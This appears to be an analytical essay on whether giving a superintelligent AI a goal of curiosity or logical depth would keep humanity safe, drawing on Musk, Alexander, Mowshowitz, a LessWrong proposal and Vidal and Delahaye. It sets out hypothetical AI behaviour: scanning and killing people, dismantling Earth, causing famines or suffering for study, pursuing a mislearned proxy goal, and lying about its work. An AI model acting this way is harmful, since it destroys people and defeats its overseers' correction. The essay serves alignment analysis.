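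The last step only requires people to be worth slightly more to the agent than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, not to be the most interesting thing in the universe. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that had already captured the rest would gain almost nothing by taking the Earth's share. But the argument is much weaker for an agent that hasn't left the Earth yet, because people use a large part of the resources within its reach.

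### What Musk says now

Musk's view of humanity's future has shifted. In 2014, he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. By July 2025, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, but Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he wanted to be there to see it either way.

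Musk also stopped treating curiosity as the main safeguard. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) reports that in late 2025 he named "truth and beauty and curiosity" as the three most important things for AI. In a fuller version on the quotation site Quotewise, he says truth keeps the AI sane, curiosity makes it foster humanity, and a sense of beauty makes the future great.

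In the February 2026 interview, Musk said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent. When Patel pointed out that people who try to understand the universe don't spread chimpanzees, Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for them. He called his predictions "only probabilities". He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, an instruction that would hardly be necessary if curiosity were sure to have the same effect.

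In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning, saying humanity could now count spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth as a success, though he was still concerned about safety. Days later, he told a gathering of Tesla owners that truth should come first among an AI's values and that its principles must not contradict each other. He also worried that a mistreated superintelligence might retaliate. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's account of that speech, *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), doesn't mention curiosity.

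The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough to protect people. An agent that maximizes interest compares people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. If identical robots are dull, it can make them different from each other. Mowshowitz adds that an agent trying to understand the universe might make the universe easier to understand, and that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

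This last worry applies if the agent is rewarded for simplicity, because it would gain by simplifying the world. But an agent rewarded for compression progress would soon have nothing left to learn in a simplified world.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), likes the idea of a curious AI but thinks xAI's plan wouldn't work and would be disastrous if it did. He points out that many scientists find fruit flies interesting, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might make half of humanity miserable to compare them with the other half. He notes that scientists have built colonies of happy rats, but once they learned what they wanted to know, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

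An advocate could answer that captivity would change the behavior the AI wants to study. A zoologist learns more about how chimpanzees live by watching them in a forest than in a cage, and nobody can find out what a free civilization will do by controlling it. This is a good reason to leave some people alone, but not everyone, since an AI with eight billion people to study could leave some free and experiment on others.

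Alexander also doubts that people would keep the AI interested. It might dissect a few thousand of them to learn the basic principles, then run simulations that need few resources. After a thousand years of human flourishing, it might prefer to study intelligent lizards. It might decide that the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

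Musk's point about lost information is the best answer here. A scan records people only as they are today, and a simplified simulation leaves out whatever its designer thought unimportant. If the only way to find out where a civilization will go is to let it run, the agent has to do that. But it could run the civilization as a detailed simulation, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the original. The agent must also still care about the answer, and whether it does depends on the formal measure. An agent rewarded for compression progress would lose reward whenever it turned its sensors from the encrypt-and-reveal device to people. An ideal information-seeker gains nothing from that device, so Musk's argument is stronger for it, at least until it has learned whatever people can teach it.

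Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal. Suppose trainers reward every action that looks curious, and the AI explores lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune. It may instead have learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is. Once it's powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. If it's curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because they would make the world more complicated.

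He concedes that this problem is no worse for Musk than for other developers. In the interview with Patel, Musk proposed using tools to trace an AI's mistakes inside its network and testing its work against physical reality. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. A formula for curiosity would at least make clear what the trainers are rewarding, though the AI might learn to pursue something else. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions would give an extremely high score to something people would find very boring, such as random noise. The billion encrypted zeros are a better example, because they would also score highly under a reward that ignores noise.

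Alexander's last argument is that if Musk makes curiosity an AI's ultimate goal, he can't change course later. If he instead builds an AI that follows orders, he can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An advocate of the curiosity goal might reply that obedience gives enormous power to whoever issues the orders. Alexander answers that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and he couldn't undo that choice.

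### Logical depth relative to human history

Musk leaves "interesting" undefined. *Proposal*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, instead offers a formula for an all-powerful machine to maximize:

score of a future = D(u/h) / D(u)

Here u describes the state of the universe and h is a record of human history so far. D(u) is the logical depth of u, the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. D(u/h) is the same thing for a computer that already has h. The formula is meant to prevent the end of human history, in which people die and all memory of them disappears, but not to produce a utopia. It is supposed to favour futures that take a lot of computing to work out from human history but little other computing.

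A commenter called Manfred asked why such a future should contain living people, when the machine could overwrite a human brain with a program for solving logic puzzles, or make its neurons fire in a pattern that encodes how long various computations take to finish. The author replied that this would lower the score by increasing D(u), which is in the denominator.

That reply fails because the same computation also increases D(u/h). If human history does not help solve the puzzles, the two depths are equal and the ratio is 1. If people carry on their history, the record h reduces the computation needed, so D(u/h) is smaller than D(u) and the ratio is below 1. The formula therefore ranks the puzzles above the continuation of human history.

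During the discussion, the author noticed a problem and suggested (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u), then D(u) − D(u/h). The next table compares all three formulas, using a depth of 40 units for human history and the author's assumption that depths add up.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People continue their history | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 40 |
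| A stored record of history, no people | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| A long computation unrelated to people | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| A long computation scrambled with the human record | 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 | −99 |

The last row comes from another of Manfred's objections. A spy can scramble a deep message with a long list of random digits, so that it looks like noise to anyone who doesn't have the list. The machine could use the random details in the human record as its list. The result would look like coin flips, which are shallow, without the record, but its shortest description given the record would include the long computation. The author answered that human history is deep, unlike random digits, but any full record of it would also contain many accidents.

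The third formula ranks the human future above both computations, but it gives the same score to a future where an archive survives with nobody left to read it. The formula measures how much work the record saves, which can't exceed the work that went into making the record. In this simplified arithmetic, both futures reach that maximum of 40.

Another commenter raised the same possibility without the arithmetic, suggesting that robots could scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility and kill every living person. The author compared this protection to freezing sick people until doctors find a cure, and thought it would still count as "maintaining human existence".

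The formulas don't protect people from misery either. Manfred imagined people enslaved as parts of a giant computer. The author contrasted this with a world where everyone makes art about the human condition and claimed that the formula would favour the artists because their work draws on humanity. Manfred saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ predictably in depth. Someone else suggested that if pain makes people think frantically, the machine might torture them to get more computing done.

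The author accepted that the formulas were seriously flawed and that the idea needed a small model and a proof. One suggested safeguard was that depth is so hard to compute that the machine would get stuck trying. But a machine could act on a rough estimate, in which case an incomputable goal would not protect people.

### Organised complexity as a value

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye use logical depth more broadly, as part of an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials. They argue that people value living things, symphonies and scientific theories because these have a long history of computation behind them and would be hard to rebuild. They call this property organised complexity and measure it by logical depth. Their three imperatives are to preserve organised complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever preserves or increases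 it. Under the third, a library's alarm system has value because it protects the books, even though it isn't very complex itself.

On this view, killing a person is wrong because it destroys a deep and unique structure, and rare species deserve special care because nobody could recover their complexity if they died out. The theory also explains why people care about paintings and old buildings, which a theory based only on happiness has to explain indirectly.

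To compare populations, we also need a way to combine depths. Suppose one person has a depth of 100 and another has 60, and we can add either 30 to the first or 20 to the second. Helping the first gives the larger total and maximum, while helping the second gives the larger minimum and product. Vidal and Delahaye describe all four goals, plus the depth of everything taken together, but don't choose among them.

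They acknowledge that their theory, strictly applied, would seem to value a genius above an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because equality fits best with democracy and makes society work better. This case for equality depends on its results, so the theory would favour inequality if an unequal society preserved and created more complexity.

Copies are a more serious problem for human safety. Two identical books together are hardly deeper than one, so Vidal and Delahaye conclude that erasing redundant copies may not be so bad when the goal is the depth of everything taken together. By the same reasoning, killing a person destroys almost no depth once an exact record of that person exists. Adding up each component's depth separately would count the killing as a loss, but it would count deleting the record as an equal loss.

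The second and third imperatives give living people an advantage over stored records, because people write new music and prove new theorems. But a machine that produced depth faster than people would have a stronger claim to the same resources.

Vidal and Delahaye answer the objection that depth is incomputable by pointing out that people already use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity. The computer scientist Hector Zenil sees an advantage in incomputable ethical frameworks because they give a direction without a final goal, though he would use restricted versions for everyday decisions. He also argues that an AI should adopt only an ethics that people are willing to adopt themselves. This condition would protect people from a theory that recommended replacing them, but only because it requires their consent, not because they are complex.

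### Living people and flourishing people

An exact description of a living population and a stored copy of that description are the same string, so by definition Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and effective complexity give them the same score. After another century, the population may have greater logical depth than the old record, but an exact simulation run from that record would reach the same depth.

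Compression progress and information gain can favour living people over a record that the agent has fully learned. The agent gets no further reward from that record, but it may still learn something new from living people. This supports Musk only when the agent has finished studying the record, since it might learn more from an unread archive than from living people.

None of these measures ranks flourishing above suffering, because none includes anyone's welfare. Suppose an agent rewarded for information gain expects to learn 1,000 bits from a happy town and 1,000 bits from a miserable one. It has no preference between them. Once it has studied the happy town, it gets more reward from studying the miserable one. If there is no miserable town and the agent can easily create one, it has a reason to do so.

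Alexander's control group, though a joke about scientists, therefore illustrates a real problem. Suppose an agent thinks a food shortage is as likely as not to make a town's people move away. If it can find out only by causing a shortage, the experiment yields 1 bit of information, and keeping everyone fed yields none. The agent would get the same reward for preventing a famine as for causing one if it learned the same amount from each.

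People who are free, healthy and educated may often do more varied things than people who are starving, so a curious agent could learn more by helping them. But this is a claim about human behaviour and doesn't follow from any definition of curiosity. The agent could also stop learning more from helping people once it had seen enough healthy ones.
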